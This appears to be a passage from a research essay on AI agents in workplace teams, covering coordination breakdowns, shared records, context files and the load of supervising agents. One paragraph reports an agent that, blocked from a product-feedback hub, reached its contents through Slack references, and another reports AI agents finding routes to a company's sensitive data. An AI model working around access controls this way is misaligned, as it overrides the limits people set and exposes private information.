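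Some teams used one copy of the agent, with one memory, in several chats, and participants worried that it might reveal to 1,500 people something it had learned in front of 20. One participant wanted the agent to follow a chat where team leads discussed early or sensitive ideas, and to use discretion about what it repeated elsewhere. People did not yet trust it to do that, so they moved conversations about hiring out of its view.

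The rule that kept private conversations separate also had a drawback. People often tell a programme manager something in confidence so that the manager can handle a group discussion better, but Team Agent could not use what it was told privately in this way. A smarter model would not have helped, because the developers had deliberately blocked this use. If they had relaxed the rule, the agent would have had to make judgements that people also find difficult. One participant said that even engineers sometimes couldn't tell which information should stay within the team.

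*Building effective human-agent teams* (2026), in which Anthropic promotes its own product, advises companies to avoid most of these judgements by drawing a few broad boundaries around whole workspaces and letting people and agents read nearly everything inside them. These boundaries determine whether an agent may read a document, but not whether the agent should mention it, and the poster would still have been inside one.

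Access rules can also be less secure than they look. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes an employee who asked the agent to find everyone who had requested a certain feature for a customer. The agent could not open the company's product-feedback hub, so it found items from the hub through Slack messages that referred to them. This was useful, but if somebody had closed the hub to keep its contents private, the same workaround would have defeated that purpose.

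### Debate mistaken for conflict, and a reply mistaken for help

Team Agent could detect when a conversation was getting long, but it often misinterpreted what the conversation meant to the people in it. One participant described discussions in which colleagues were only adding points of view, but the agent picked out two positions, treated them as a disagreement and suggested a meeting. Another participant said this created a social obligation, because two colleagues had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted.

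The agent's emoji reactions caused a different kind of confusion. People in a team chat often react to a message to show that they have seen it or dealt with it. When the agent added reactions, colleagues had to work out what they meant, if anything.

This mattered most when somebody needed help. One participant noticed that when the agent reacted in a group thread, teammates kept quiet because they assumed somebody was handling the problem. "But really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all," said the participant, who called this a "bystander effect". A reply in a chat normally suggests that a person has taken an interest, much as picking up a paper strip showed that a Paris controller had taken on an aircraft, and the agent's response looked similar enough to stop people from offering help. Unless an agent could fix the problem itself, it would have to stay quiet or make clear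 that the person was still waiting.

Emojis can work well as signals between people and agents when everyone knows what they mean. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview with Slack's chief product officer, Jaime DeLanghe, describes a channel where a person's emoji reaction adds an item to a list and an agent picks up the task.

### A lost document, an obscure bug and a crowded channel

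Some participants valued Team Agent highly, and one called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that a participant had sent a month earlier and that had since got lost in the chat. The lead approved it. Agents are well suited to this task because they can search a long chat history that nobody has time to reread. The agent's tendency to treat old and new files alike did no harm here, because the lead could judge whether the design was still worth using.

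The agent also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. The same participant complained that the agent's unprompted investigations had "polluted" documents when it misread the situation. Turning off these investigations would have prevented that, but the team might never have found the bug.

In a channel with 1,500 members, Team Agent nudged two people who were dominating the conversation to move to a side thread. Elsewhere, it suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting. Participants appreciated both suggestions, although others found very similar ones irritating. The reactions probably differed because two people can inconvenience 1,500 others just by posting a lot, whatever they are discussing. In a small team's debate, a high number of messages is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

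Timing also seems to affect whether people welcome an unrequested suggestion. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who used a proactive coding assistant in their own work for five days in 2025. The assistant offered advice on code quality 229 times. Developers took up 52% of the offers made just after a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. They took up 31% of the offers made after they had declined an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62% of them. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

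The study does not isolate the effect of timing, because the offers also differed in content. One was a review of finished work, while the other was more help from an assistant whose suggestion the developer had just rejected. In addition, fewer than half of the machines active on the first day were still active on the fifth. Still, the result fits the complaints about Team Agent. It also suggests why timing is harder in a team chat, since software can detect a commit but has no equally clear sign that a group has finished thinking.

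### Why people disagreed about the same behaviour

An engineering lead told Team Agent to stop talking in a team-wide channel. The agent replied privately that it appreciated the feedback but would rather not have received it in public. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and a colleague concluded, "It has a feeling." In another team, the agent misread a sarcastic joke and also objected privately, this time to the joke's tone, and a participant was "freaked" out.

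Qadri and colleagues found that people had no shared idea of what the agent was, so each person had to decide what behaviour was appropriate. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and one member trusted it more because it was sociable. Another participant objected that even a personal assistant would never send encouraging emojis. Several people thought feedback on someone's conduct should come only from a manager or senior colleague. One manager didn't want praise from the agent, but could imagine it usefully pointing out the manager's own bad behaviour in the chat if nobody else dared to.

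Reactions also depended on whether people felt their team had chosen to experiment with the agent. Those who did were patient with its mistakes, and one compared it to a puppy. Another participant, who felt it had been "thrust upon us", objected to nearly everything it did unprompted. Every member had signed a consent form, but signing may not feel like much of a choice when the rest of the team is waiting to start. The agent was also supposed to send private messages only to people who had agreed to them, yet another participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing.

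The interviews can't establish which came first, since people who had a bad experience with the agent may remember its introduction less fondly. Either way, no single personality would have suited everyone. Because they all shared the same agent, changing its personality for one person could annoy another. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

### Letting an agent earn its autonomy

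Participants repeatedly compared the agent to a new employee. A team usually gives a junior colleague easy tasks first and harder ones once they do those well, but Team Agent started with nearly all of its powers. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one participant said. Early mistakes had lasting effects: one person learned not to trust the agent and began ignoring it, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

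Some teams set their own limits. One kept the agent to low-stakes tasks in the team's chat, where members could correct mistakes before anyone else saw them. Qadri and colleagues recommend that an agent start under tight restrictions by default and gain freedom as it proves reliable. Their evidence is that people wanted this and a few teams tried it, but they did not compare those teams with others to see whether this reduced breakdowns.

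Participants also noticed a weakness in the comparison with a new employee. A person who is excellent at debugging usually has some idea of how to behave in a group chat, but an agent can be very good at one and terrible at the other. An agent's success on easy tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how it will handle a different kind of task. It makes more sense to give an agent autonomy separately for each type of work, based on how well it has done that work.

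Anthropic describes its own teams delegating work to AI agents. One engineering leader with a large backlog had some agents sort the items by complexity and others write code for the simpler ones. At first, people reviewed every decision and marked those that needed human judgement. The agents took on harder changes as the results improved. The company also advises retesting agents when the underlying model changes, so an agent's past record may be a poor guide to how it will perform after an upgrade. This is a vendor's success story with no figures for failures, but it shows that the approach is practical for work that people can check.

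A team also needs to know whether the agent has learned from a correction. One Team Agent user told the agent to stop responding so much. It agreed, but the user had no idea where in its memory the instruction had gone. Todorova describes a clearer arrangement at Anthropic, where a lawyer uses an agent to check marketing material. When the lawyer asked the agent to verify certain claims itself in future, it added the request to its standing instructions. Each Friday, it proposes further changes based on the lawyers' feedback, and she decides whether to approve them.

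### When AI directs the work

Team Agent's users could ignore it, and some did. People have less room to do that when an organisation expects them to follow an AI system's output. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems in their jobs. They found that what people needed depended on who made the decision and who had to answer for it:

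| Workers | What the system did | Who had to justify the outcome | What workers wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six doctors | Suggested diagnoses or flagged possible problems | The doctor, who made the final decision | Warnings about when a suggestion might be unreliable |
| Five bank staff | Approved or refused loans | The employee facing the customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to record unusual circumstances |
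| Five people in retail, recruitment, marketing and supply chains | Assigned work or made the recommendation that everyone started from | Anyone who departed from the system's output | A way to question patterns in its decisions, and people to discuss them with |

The bank staff had the most obvious problem. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. The officer could only apologise, because the system had given no reason that would help the other friend do better next time.

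Unstated coordination suffered most where AI directed people's work. At a branch of a multinational chain, a scheduling system assigned staff to stations. One crew member wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar and suspected that the system favoured faster workers, but had no way to check. When somebody came in to make sure that staff were following the system, the staff followed it for a while and then went back to arranging things as they liked. The crew member also missed talking to managers and other workers, because there was now much less reason to.

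Lee and colleagues describe this as a change from coordination to compliance. Workers had been able to ask managers and colleagues questions, learn from them and negotiate exceptions, but the system replaced only their role in handing out assignments. The change did not require strict enforcement. A recruiting director said that colleagues usually went along with the AI's recommendation because anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Team Agent's unwanted meeting invitations put people in a similar but milder position.

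Managers also had good reasons for wanting compliance. A supply chain analyst complained that when someone ignores the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". A worker who sees only their own assignment may not realise that others depend on it. With a human manager, they might have learned this by asking for a change and hearing why it would cause trouble.

The study is less direct evidence about today's agents than its date suggests. The interviews took place by 2024, when the researchers published the other half of the same two-part session. Some of the systems may also have followed fixed rules instead of using a language model. Each type of system appeared mainly in one line of work, so differences between the types could come from working in banking or medicine as much as from the AI's role. But the researchers visited people at work and watched them demonstrate the systems,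 so the accounts have a firmer basis than conversation alone.

### Talking where the agent can't see

Several of Team Agent's users felt watched. Qadri and colleagues point out that it gathered and stored data much as the email and chat systems people already used did. Unlike those systems, it joined in and commented on how people spoke. One participant felt pressure to be "super positive" in case the agent complained. Others set up private chats without it, and one suspected that their team was using the main chat less, though the researchers did not measure whether use had fallen.

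Other evidence on whether AI reduces talk between colleagues is mixed. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a survey of 152 people in software teams, includes comments that colleagues now turn to AI before each other. Yet in its statistical models, AI adoption had either no association or a positive one with interaction among colleagues. The survey compared different people instead of following the same teams over time, so both findings could be right. For instance, teams that already talk a lot might be quicker to adopt AI and then talk somewhat less than they used to.

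A retreat into private chats would be a particular problem for agents that learn from a team's conversations. Anthropic encourages customers to work in public channels, where agents can read what they write. DeLanghe gives similar advice, but says that people often use private messages because they are uncomfortable showing unfinished work. An agent that links to drafts and comments on jokes gives them another reason to write privately. The agent would then have a record with fewer of the team's doubts, early ideas and disagreements than before it arrived.

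## Why shared records are not enough in long projects with agents

Some teams work in shared records rather than private chats. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) describe how their own group at Microsoft Research tried to make as much of its work as possible available to both people and AI agents. From March to October 2026, they kept their goals, specifications, key documents and a transcript of every meeting, 186 in all, in one repository called the Assembly. But the researchers often changed their thinking without updating the written goals, which the agents consulted first.

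The paper presents this case alongside studies of two other teams, with different evidence for each. The researchers observed five working sessions of a scientific team that works with large biological datasets, interviewed the four participants and read some of their AI chats. They ran a workshop for a machine-learning team, interviewed seven members and sent them a survey, so they know about that team's work only from what its members told them. In the Assembly, the researchers studied themselves, partly through written reflections that an agent helped them produce. They present the three cases as a source of ideas, which they have not yet tested on other teams.

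### Build, act, drift and rebuild

Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well people and agents maintain a workable basis for coordinating their actions as a project changes. This doesn't require everyone to agree or know the same things. A biologist and a statistician can work together for years without being able to do each other's jobs, as long as each knows what the other is relying on.

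They describe a cycle in how this basis changes. People build enough shared understanding to start work, for instance by agreeing on a goal. They act on it, and their actions change the situation. Their interpretations then drift apart, and they eventually have to rebuild a common basis before going on. The stages can overlap. Drift can be useful, as when somebody discovers a better approach, but it becomes a problem when two people's actions no longer fit together.

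The machine-learning team went through this cycle every few weeks. It set objectives each quarter, planned work in two-week sprints, and held reviews every two weeks and smaller meetings every week. Between meetings, members could believe they were pursuing the same objective while differing slightly about priorities, next steps or what would count as success. Because nobody openly disagreed, these differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting.

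The team's many records were scattered across chat channels, slide decks, code repositories and personal notes. The slides recorded what the team had decided but seldom why. Anyone who missed a meeting usually caught up by asking a colleague, which left no record. Members also reported that agents were producing more code and analysis, which widened the gap between what the team made and what any one person understood. The study did not compare this with a period before agents, and this kind of drift also happens in teams without them, so agents may have sped up an existing problem.

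### One question, three answers

The scientific team had a better way to find such differences early. Before writing any code, an agent asked the team structured questions, one at a time, about choices they might otherwise have left unstated. The team called this a question loop. Members often gathered around a single session, argued about each question and agreed on an answer. Three colleagues once gave three different answers to the same question.

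In a hypothetical medical project, an agent asks which patients responded to a treatment. A doctor might think of symptoms, a biologist of a blood marker, and a statistician of whatever the dataset recorded. They could have used the word "responded" in meetings for months without noticing that they meant different things by it.

The answers went into a specification, a text file with the study's research questions, constraints, terms and decisions, which the agent then used for the analysis. Members said they left these sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood. Besides the agent's output, the team benefited because people who had worked out their differences could work better with each other.

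Question loops show that agents can bring unstated assumptions into the open, so they can help coordination as well as threaten it. But the software was designed for one person in charge. One member typed while the others talked, and some of their objections, rephrasings and side decisions did not reach the prompt or the specification, so the agent might receive a conclusion without the argument behind it.

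This caused trouble when people handed work over. A single analysis might need checking by several specialists, and the shared code showed what the agent had done but not enough of the reasoning for someone else to continue. Members improvised explanations for colleagues in other disciplines, and some of the original intent was lost. The team also had a shared store of notes, slides and data definitions, called Common Context. It helped agents connect studies and saved people from re-explaining everything, but it didn't flag changes, and members didn't necessarily check it for updates.

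### How a goal file goes out of date

Lindley and colleagues use a file from the Assembly to explain how a record can become misleading without anyone editing it. Before meeting an engineering stakeholder, the group wrote in a goal file that the purpose was to demonstrate its technology and explore ways to work together. An agent used this file to help write a specification with an outline and timeline for the meeting. A second agent, set up to plan presentations, could then produce slides from the goal, the specification and other named sources.

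The goal file was current when the first agent used it, and somebody on the team had judged it good enough to act on. People then revised the slides. If they moved away from the original purpose, the slides would reflect the new purpose while the goal file still stated the old one. Once the meeting was over, the file would be out of date either way, except as a record of what the group had intended, even though its wording had not changed.

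The paper doesn't report that an agent made a mistake because of this file. But an agent could make one later if somebody asked it to prepare a second meeting with the same engineers and it started from the old goal. An expiry date would prevent that, because everyone knew when the first meeting would take place. It would not help with a goal that changes gradually while people are revising something else.

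People could also disagree about whether the goal was current. Some members might support it more than others, and the engineers might come to the meeting with a different purpose. An "approved" label would hide these differences. Suchman's point that someone has to match a plan to the situation therefore applies to goal files too, and on a long project someone has to do this again each time the file is used.

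Keeping the files current was articulation work, and the group found it difficult even though its members study such work for a living. They kept introducing new tools for writing and discussing goals, and never fully agreed on how to write the goals. Another, simpler reason for the difficulty is probably that people who know a goal has changed don't need to check the file, so they have little reason to correct it.

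### The case for recording everything

One could reasonably argue that the Assembly did not record enough. Some of its members' ideas developed in their conversations with agents, which were not kept in the shared repository. If every meeting, chat and decision were on record, an agent could see that the goal had changed and when. On this view, a file misleads an agent only because the agent can't access the newer information.

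This argument is stronger than it may seem, because much unstated coordination is audible. A microphone in the Bakerloo line control room would have picked up the controller's muttering and phone calls. In the florist's case, a year of call records might have shown the agent that the coordinator's colleague always phoned small suppliers before they got bad news. An agent that inferred habits from behaviour could even learn things that people would never tell an interviewer. An archive too large for today's models to use well may still be useful to later ones.

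Anthropic has gone a long way in this direction. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, argue that the company is worth studying because it has thoroughly shaped its work around AI. They describe private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). Anthropic sells the agents, so it has an interest in this way of working, but it also accepts the inconvenience itself.

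Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has a similar policy. Its coding agent works with people only in open channels on the company's Slack. The columnist Sarah O'Connor discusses both companies in the Financial Times (O'Connor, 2026), in a piece also published in The Irish Times as *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026). She reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, compares the arrangement to a "Lehrwerkstatt", a German training workshop, because employees can watch one another using the agent and pick up good habits without a course or a manager. Employees would benefit in this way even if the agent learned nothing from the channel.

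O'Connor also accepts that human memory is a poor way to store knowledge. Organisations keep much of their knowledge in the heads of particular people, who misremember it or leave. A new employee who could query a complete and up-to-date record would be much better off than one who had to find the right colleague.

### What it costs to put everything on record

Her main objection is that many people won't like working this way. At the Financial Times, she can write in the publishing software, where editors and colleagues can see the unfinished article, but she always writes on her own computer and pastes in the final draft. She also cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that too much transparency in open workplaces led people to restrain themselves in ways that backfired and discouraged experiments.

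Surveillance is a problem for staff whether or not it helps the agents. Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* that Anthropic itself has said leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched. O'Connor adds that a company that puts this much of its knowledge into an AI system gives power to the system's owner. This matters less for Anthropic, which owns its model, than for its customers.

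It may also make the record worse. O'Connor expects private conversations to continue whatever the policy, gradually making the agents' picture of the organisation less accurate in ways that are hard to spot. The private chats that some of Team Agent's users set up are an early sign of this.

A large archive also attracts intruders, and recording a conversation makes it possible for them to steal it. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a security startup called Cathedral said its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to find routes to sensitive information at Anthropic, including meeting transcripts and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed only that the researchers had got into a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems.

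Recording hasn't removed the need to talk, either. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. The company's growth and the hiring of more non-technical staff explain part of the rise, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical employees who don't manage anyone. This could mean that records are a poor substitute for conversation, or that agents have taken over the other work and left people with the decisions; the figures are consistent with both explanations.

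### Do written instructions make agents better at their work?

Coding agents allow a more controlled test of what written records can do. Each session, these agents load instruction files, known as context files, which usually describe how the code is organised, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four combinations of agent and model real programming tasks with and without context files. They took 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a context file, and another 300 from popular projects that had none. Agents worked with no file, with an AI-generated file or, in the lesser-known projects, with the developers' own. An attempt succeeded if the code passed a set of tests.

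Success rates rose by an average of 2.4% with the developers' files and fell slightly with the AI-generated ones. Neither change was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-generated ones. Costs rose by at least 20% on average with AI-generated files and by up to 19% with the developers', because agents ran more tests and read more of the code. Descriptions of how the code was organised did not help agents find the relevant parts any sooner. One model wasted steps searching for the context file and rereading it when the text was already in its prompt.

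*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with Claude Code and Codex. Across 288 runs on 17 tasks, context files had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct, although the study could not rule out a difference of up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Attempts failed because the agents chose the wrong design or connected parts of the program incorrectly, and nothing in a context file would have helped them do better. More capable models should reduce these failures even if teams don't change what they write down.

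The study by Gloaguen and colleagues is weak evidence that giving agents context is not enough, though Lindley and colleagues cite it in support of that view. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, and some were empty, so Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite them with precise specifications, using the real solution as a guide. This made the test fair, but it also gave the agents much of what a colleague would ordinarily have had to know. Gloaguen and colleagues also removed each project's history of changes, which an agent could otherwise have searched. The study therefore shows that agents gain little from a short guide to code they can read for themselves, but not what they would gain from a searchable record of the discussions behind that code.

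One finding by Gloaguen and colleagues does support writing things down. When a context file mentioned a particular tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. So a team with an unusual convention can write it down and expect agents to follow it. Passing a test usually doesn't depend on such conventions, but colleagues may care about them a good deal. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that an agent could not find elsewhere in the project.

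The poor results for AI-generated files don't show whether the notes that agents save for themselves are useful. Those files summarised existing code, whereas an agent's notes can include what it learned from a failed attempt or a user's correction. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that methods for learning from earlier tasks might produce more useful files. They found little sign that using a stronger model would be enough. When two stronger models wrote the files for weaker ones, results improved by 2% on one set of tasks and got worse by 3% on the other.

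### Missing, buried and outdated knowledge

Part of the disagreement about recording comes from treating three problems as one. Suppose a research team decides to leave a faulty sensor's readings out of an analysis, and an agent later updates the results. The agent could make a mistake because nobody recorded the decision, because it never found the record, or because the decision no longer applied when it found the record.

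| Problem | What happened to the decision about the sensor | What more recording would do | What a better model would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Two colleagues made it in the corridor | Capture it, if they have the conversation where the system can hear | Notice odd readings and ask about them |
| Recorded but not found | It is in one of several hundred transcripts | Add to the material the agent has to search | Search more widely and recognise that the decision is relevant |
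| Found but no longer valid | A technician has since corrected the readings | Help only if somebody mentions the correction on record | Spot a later record that conflicts with the decision, if there is one |

Recording helps most with the first problem, but it cannot capture what nobody says. The three scientists had no reason to explain their assumptions to one another, because each thought the others shared them. Transcripts of all their meetings might not have revealed that their assumptions differed, but one well-chosen question did. An agent is likely to be more useful for uncovering such assumptions if it asks questions instead of only listening.

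The second problem is the one better models are most likely to solve. The Assembly's members found it hard to tell which of their many documents an agent was using, and the scientific team's agents did not reliably bring up earlier work when it mattered. Both are failures of search, and agents have been getting better at search. Team Agent found a lost design document, which shows that agents can already search better than people.

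Outdated knowledge is harder to deal with because the record looks the same as it did when it was right. O'Connor gives an example from Anthropic, where agents kept sending an employee requests for T-shirts and mugs after the employee's job had changed. The agents had found the employee's name in a months-old document about Claude merchandise and drawn a sensible conclusion from it. A better agent might have checked a newer record of the employee's duties, if one existed, but it would first have needed a reason to doubt the old one.

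Team Agent's trouble with old and speculative files showed that an agent can't simply prefer whatever is newest. A related issue arose in both papers that Çögenli developed with AI, where the question changed from whether the system could recall earlier material to whether that material was still usable.

Before relying on a goal file, an agent could compare it with recent meeting transcripts and ask the team whether the goal still stands. Lindley and colleagues think such checks matter most when a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. Someone on the team would still have to answer, and might find, as the scientists did, that colleagues would have answered differently.

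## How much work it takes to supervise agents

An occasional question from one AI agent about whether a goal still stands is easy to answer, but someone who runs ten agents at once may spend most of the day answering questions, reading results and working out which agent needs help first. The most detailed figures on this work come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies sell agents, and their employees use them unusually heavily and have skills and tools that most offices lack, so the figures are a better guide to what supervision involves than to how much of it another company should expect.

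### Six agent hours for every working hour

Wilmers and colleagues studied Anthropic using personnel records, logs of AI use, measures of output in different jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees. They found that by August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 hours for every employee hour in the research departments.

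According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, agent hours included only sessions that an employee was directing, not agents that ran entirely on their own. If an agent split its task among several helper agents, the study added up the hours of all the helpers. It calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

By this definition, the average employee was responsible for about 240 agent hours a week, equivalent to six agents running throughout the working day. Some of these would be helpers that reported to another agent, so the employee did not necessarily have six conversations to follow. Agent hours are also a poor measure of work done, because ten agents that search the same files for an hour count as ten hours.

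### Why an idle agent is not necessarily a loss

In these interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. The waiting is not necessarily waste. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

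Leaving an agent idle often matters very little, because agents cost money mainly when they run. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for some OpenAI researchers. An agent that is waiting for a reply costs almost nothing, so there is often little reason to hire extra staff to keep it busy.

A faster model can increase the share of time an agent is idle. Suppose an agent works for two minutes and then waits eight minutes for a person to answer, so it is idle 80% of the time. If a new model does the same work in one minute and the person still takes eight, the agent is idle 89% of the time, although the job finishes sooner.

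If the same person runs five of the original agents, and each needs an answer every ten minutes, a request arrives every two minutes on average. If a proper answer takes two minutes, the person is fully occupied while every agent is still idle 80% of the time. The only ways to keep these agents busier are to bring in more people, have the agents ask less often, or give each request less thought.

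Waiting is a problem when a customer or colleague needs the result. It could also cause mistakes if an agent stops on Friday and on Monday resumes a plan that people have since changed. The 80% figure doesn't measure how often either happens. The logs also don't record whether a person is carefully reading the agent's work or is away, although more careful reading would probably be a good thing.

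### More text than anyone could read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted this output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the resulting times for four groups of departments, and the word counts below are calculated from those times at the same speed.

| Department | Hours needed to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week | Approximate number of words |
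|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

An engineer who read for all 168 hours of a week could get through less than half of the output. But nobody needs to read all of it, just as a manager with six human subordinates doesn't need to read every email they send. An agent's output includes commands, abandoned attempts and code that a test can check faster than a reader can.

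However, 250 words a minute is optimistic for the parts that do need checking. An accountant can read a paragraph about a payment in seconds and then spend an hour finding out whether the supplier ever delivered the goods. The table is therefore a poor guide to how long supervision takes, but it does show that people in engineering and finance must be choosing what to read, so how they choose matters a lot.

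Agents give their supervisors little help in judging which requests are urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to small children, one with a bleeding finger and another announcing, "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency". Both sound equally urgent. By contrast, an air traffic planning controller in Paris could show how urgent a flight was by where she put its paper strip.

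Hochstein connects the engineer's complaint to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that developed in the 1980s around the automation of dangerous work. More than twenty years ago, Gary Klein, David Woods and others in that field argued that automation can be a good team member only if it can observe what people are doing and infer what they intend. An agent at Anthropic may detect that its own task has stopped, but not that the engineer is busy with a worse problem.

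### Managing agents as articulation work

Employees have responded by building tools and routines for managing their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and it rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29%. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions, planning work for several agents, setting one agent to review another's output, and making dashboards that show which agents are stuck. One employee built an agent to sort requests from other agents.

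Much of this is what Strauss called articulation work. People now do a good part of it in writing, through software that keeps a record, so researchers can count it.

The count is rough because an automatic classifier judged a sample of 2,000 chats from one-line summaries. It gives a share of sessions, not of the working day, and it leaves out coordination that never goes through Claude, such as two engineers talking over lunch about which agent to trust with a database. It also leaves out meetings, although Wilmers and colleagues describe jumping into one as the typical break from managing agents.

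More meta-work doesn't necessarily mean more overhead, because an afternoon spent writing instructions for an agent may save many afternoons of correcting it. But instructions can go out of date, like the goal file in the Assembly, and somebody has to notice when they do. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

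### What the supervision produced

All this effort would be easy to justify if the agents made people much more productive, and at Anthropic they apparently did. Compared with December 2025, output per person rose in each of these jobs:

| Job | What the researchers counted | Latest level, compared with December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Saved sets of code changes | 5.1 times |
| Data scientists | Database queries | 3.1 times |
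| Legal staff | Contracts | 3.1 times |
| Salespeople | Deals | 1.7 times |
| Recruiters | Hires | 1.4 times |

The gains were smallest for deals and hires, which need a customer or candidate to agree. This fits the idea that agents speed up the parts of a job that the company can do alone, although five jobs are too few to establish it.

These totals can't show how much of the growth came from agents, because the company tripled in size within a year and its revenue rose sharply. Salespeople, for example, close more deals when more customers want the product. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, and found that output rose after adoption. They counted someone as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, and controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone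 in a given month.

Engineers chose when to start using agents, which weakens the comparison. Someone who had just taken on a large, repetitive project would have had a good reason to start using agents and would have saved more changes even without them. Dominguez trusts the figure of 5.1 least. The number of saved changes is a weak measure of value, since an engineer can save the same work as one large change or ten small ones.

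The researchers also looked for signs that the extra code was worse. They compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often within 90 days, which is reassuring about obvious faults. But this measure includes only faults that someone finds, and engineers have far more agent output than they can read. Outsiders can't examine the question further because Anthropic published only aggregated results.

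### How often agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed unaided 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents improving this quickly may soon need much less help, which would leave supervisors with less to do.

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Missing context probably doesn't explain much of this gap, since both kinds of work leave plenty of records for an agent to read. Inference code may be harder to write, in which case better models should close the gap without any change in how people work together.

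A higher success rate doesn't reduce the work of checking proportionally. Suppose a researcher gives agents 20 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks. About 16 of the monitoring tasks and five of the coding tasks will succeed, but the researcher doesn't know in advance which ones. Coding failures are often easy to notice because the code crashes or fails a test. But an agent that overlooks a fault in a training run may report that all is well, as it would if there were no fault. The four failed monitoring tasks could therefore take longer to find than the 15 failed coding tasks.

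The figures also start when somebody hands over a task, so they leave out the time spent deciding to give it to an agent and describing it well enough for the agent to do it.

### From approving steps to checking results

Many agents ask permission before they change a file or run a command. People can answer these requests one at a time, or let the agent carry on and review what it has done. Logs show that agents are working unsupervised for longer. Anthropic (2025) reported that Claude Code completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

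These figures come from August 2025, so today's agents probably run for longer. Anthropic combined the logs with a survey of 132 engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, although they used Claude for about 60% of it. Some took full delegation to mean work that needed no checking, and others work that needed only a light check.

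The engineers had moved much of their supervision to other points in the job, such as choosing tasks they could check easily. One called Claude "absolutely amazing" for work that took much less effort to check than to do. They kept most design decisions for themselves. Several had started with simple requests and handed over harder ones as they gained confidence. One compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

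A drop in the number of interruptions can mean that supervision has improved or that it has lapsed. An engineer who lets an agent take 20 steps and then runs a thorough set of tests may be supervising it better than one who clicks "approve" 20 times without reading. But the engineer may also have stopped paying attention because the agent has been reliable so far. The number of actions between interruptions doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

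The timing of checks also depends on whether anyone can undo the agent's steps. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, so a check at the end is often soon enough. In the florist's case, a check at the end would have come after she had received the email. An office that copies programmers' habits should probably still require approval before anything is sent outside the office.

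Checking can use up the time that an agent saves. On most kinds of task, the surveyed Anthropic staff reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more, but some spent much longer than before because they had to clean up Claude's code and work out how it functioned. These are the staff's own estimates, and Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation METR in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

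One engineer chose not to delegate a job to Claude because writing a good enough prompt would have taken longer than doing the work, not because of the quality of Claude's code. "There is a lot of intrinsic information that I just have," the engineer said, about how the team's code worked. Counts of approvals or failures don't capture this effect of unstated knowledge, because the agent never receives the task.

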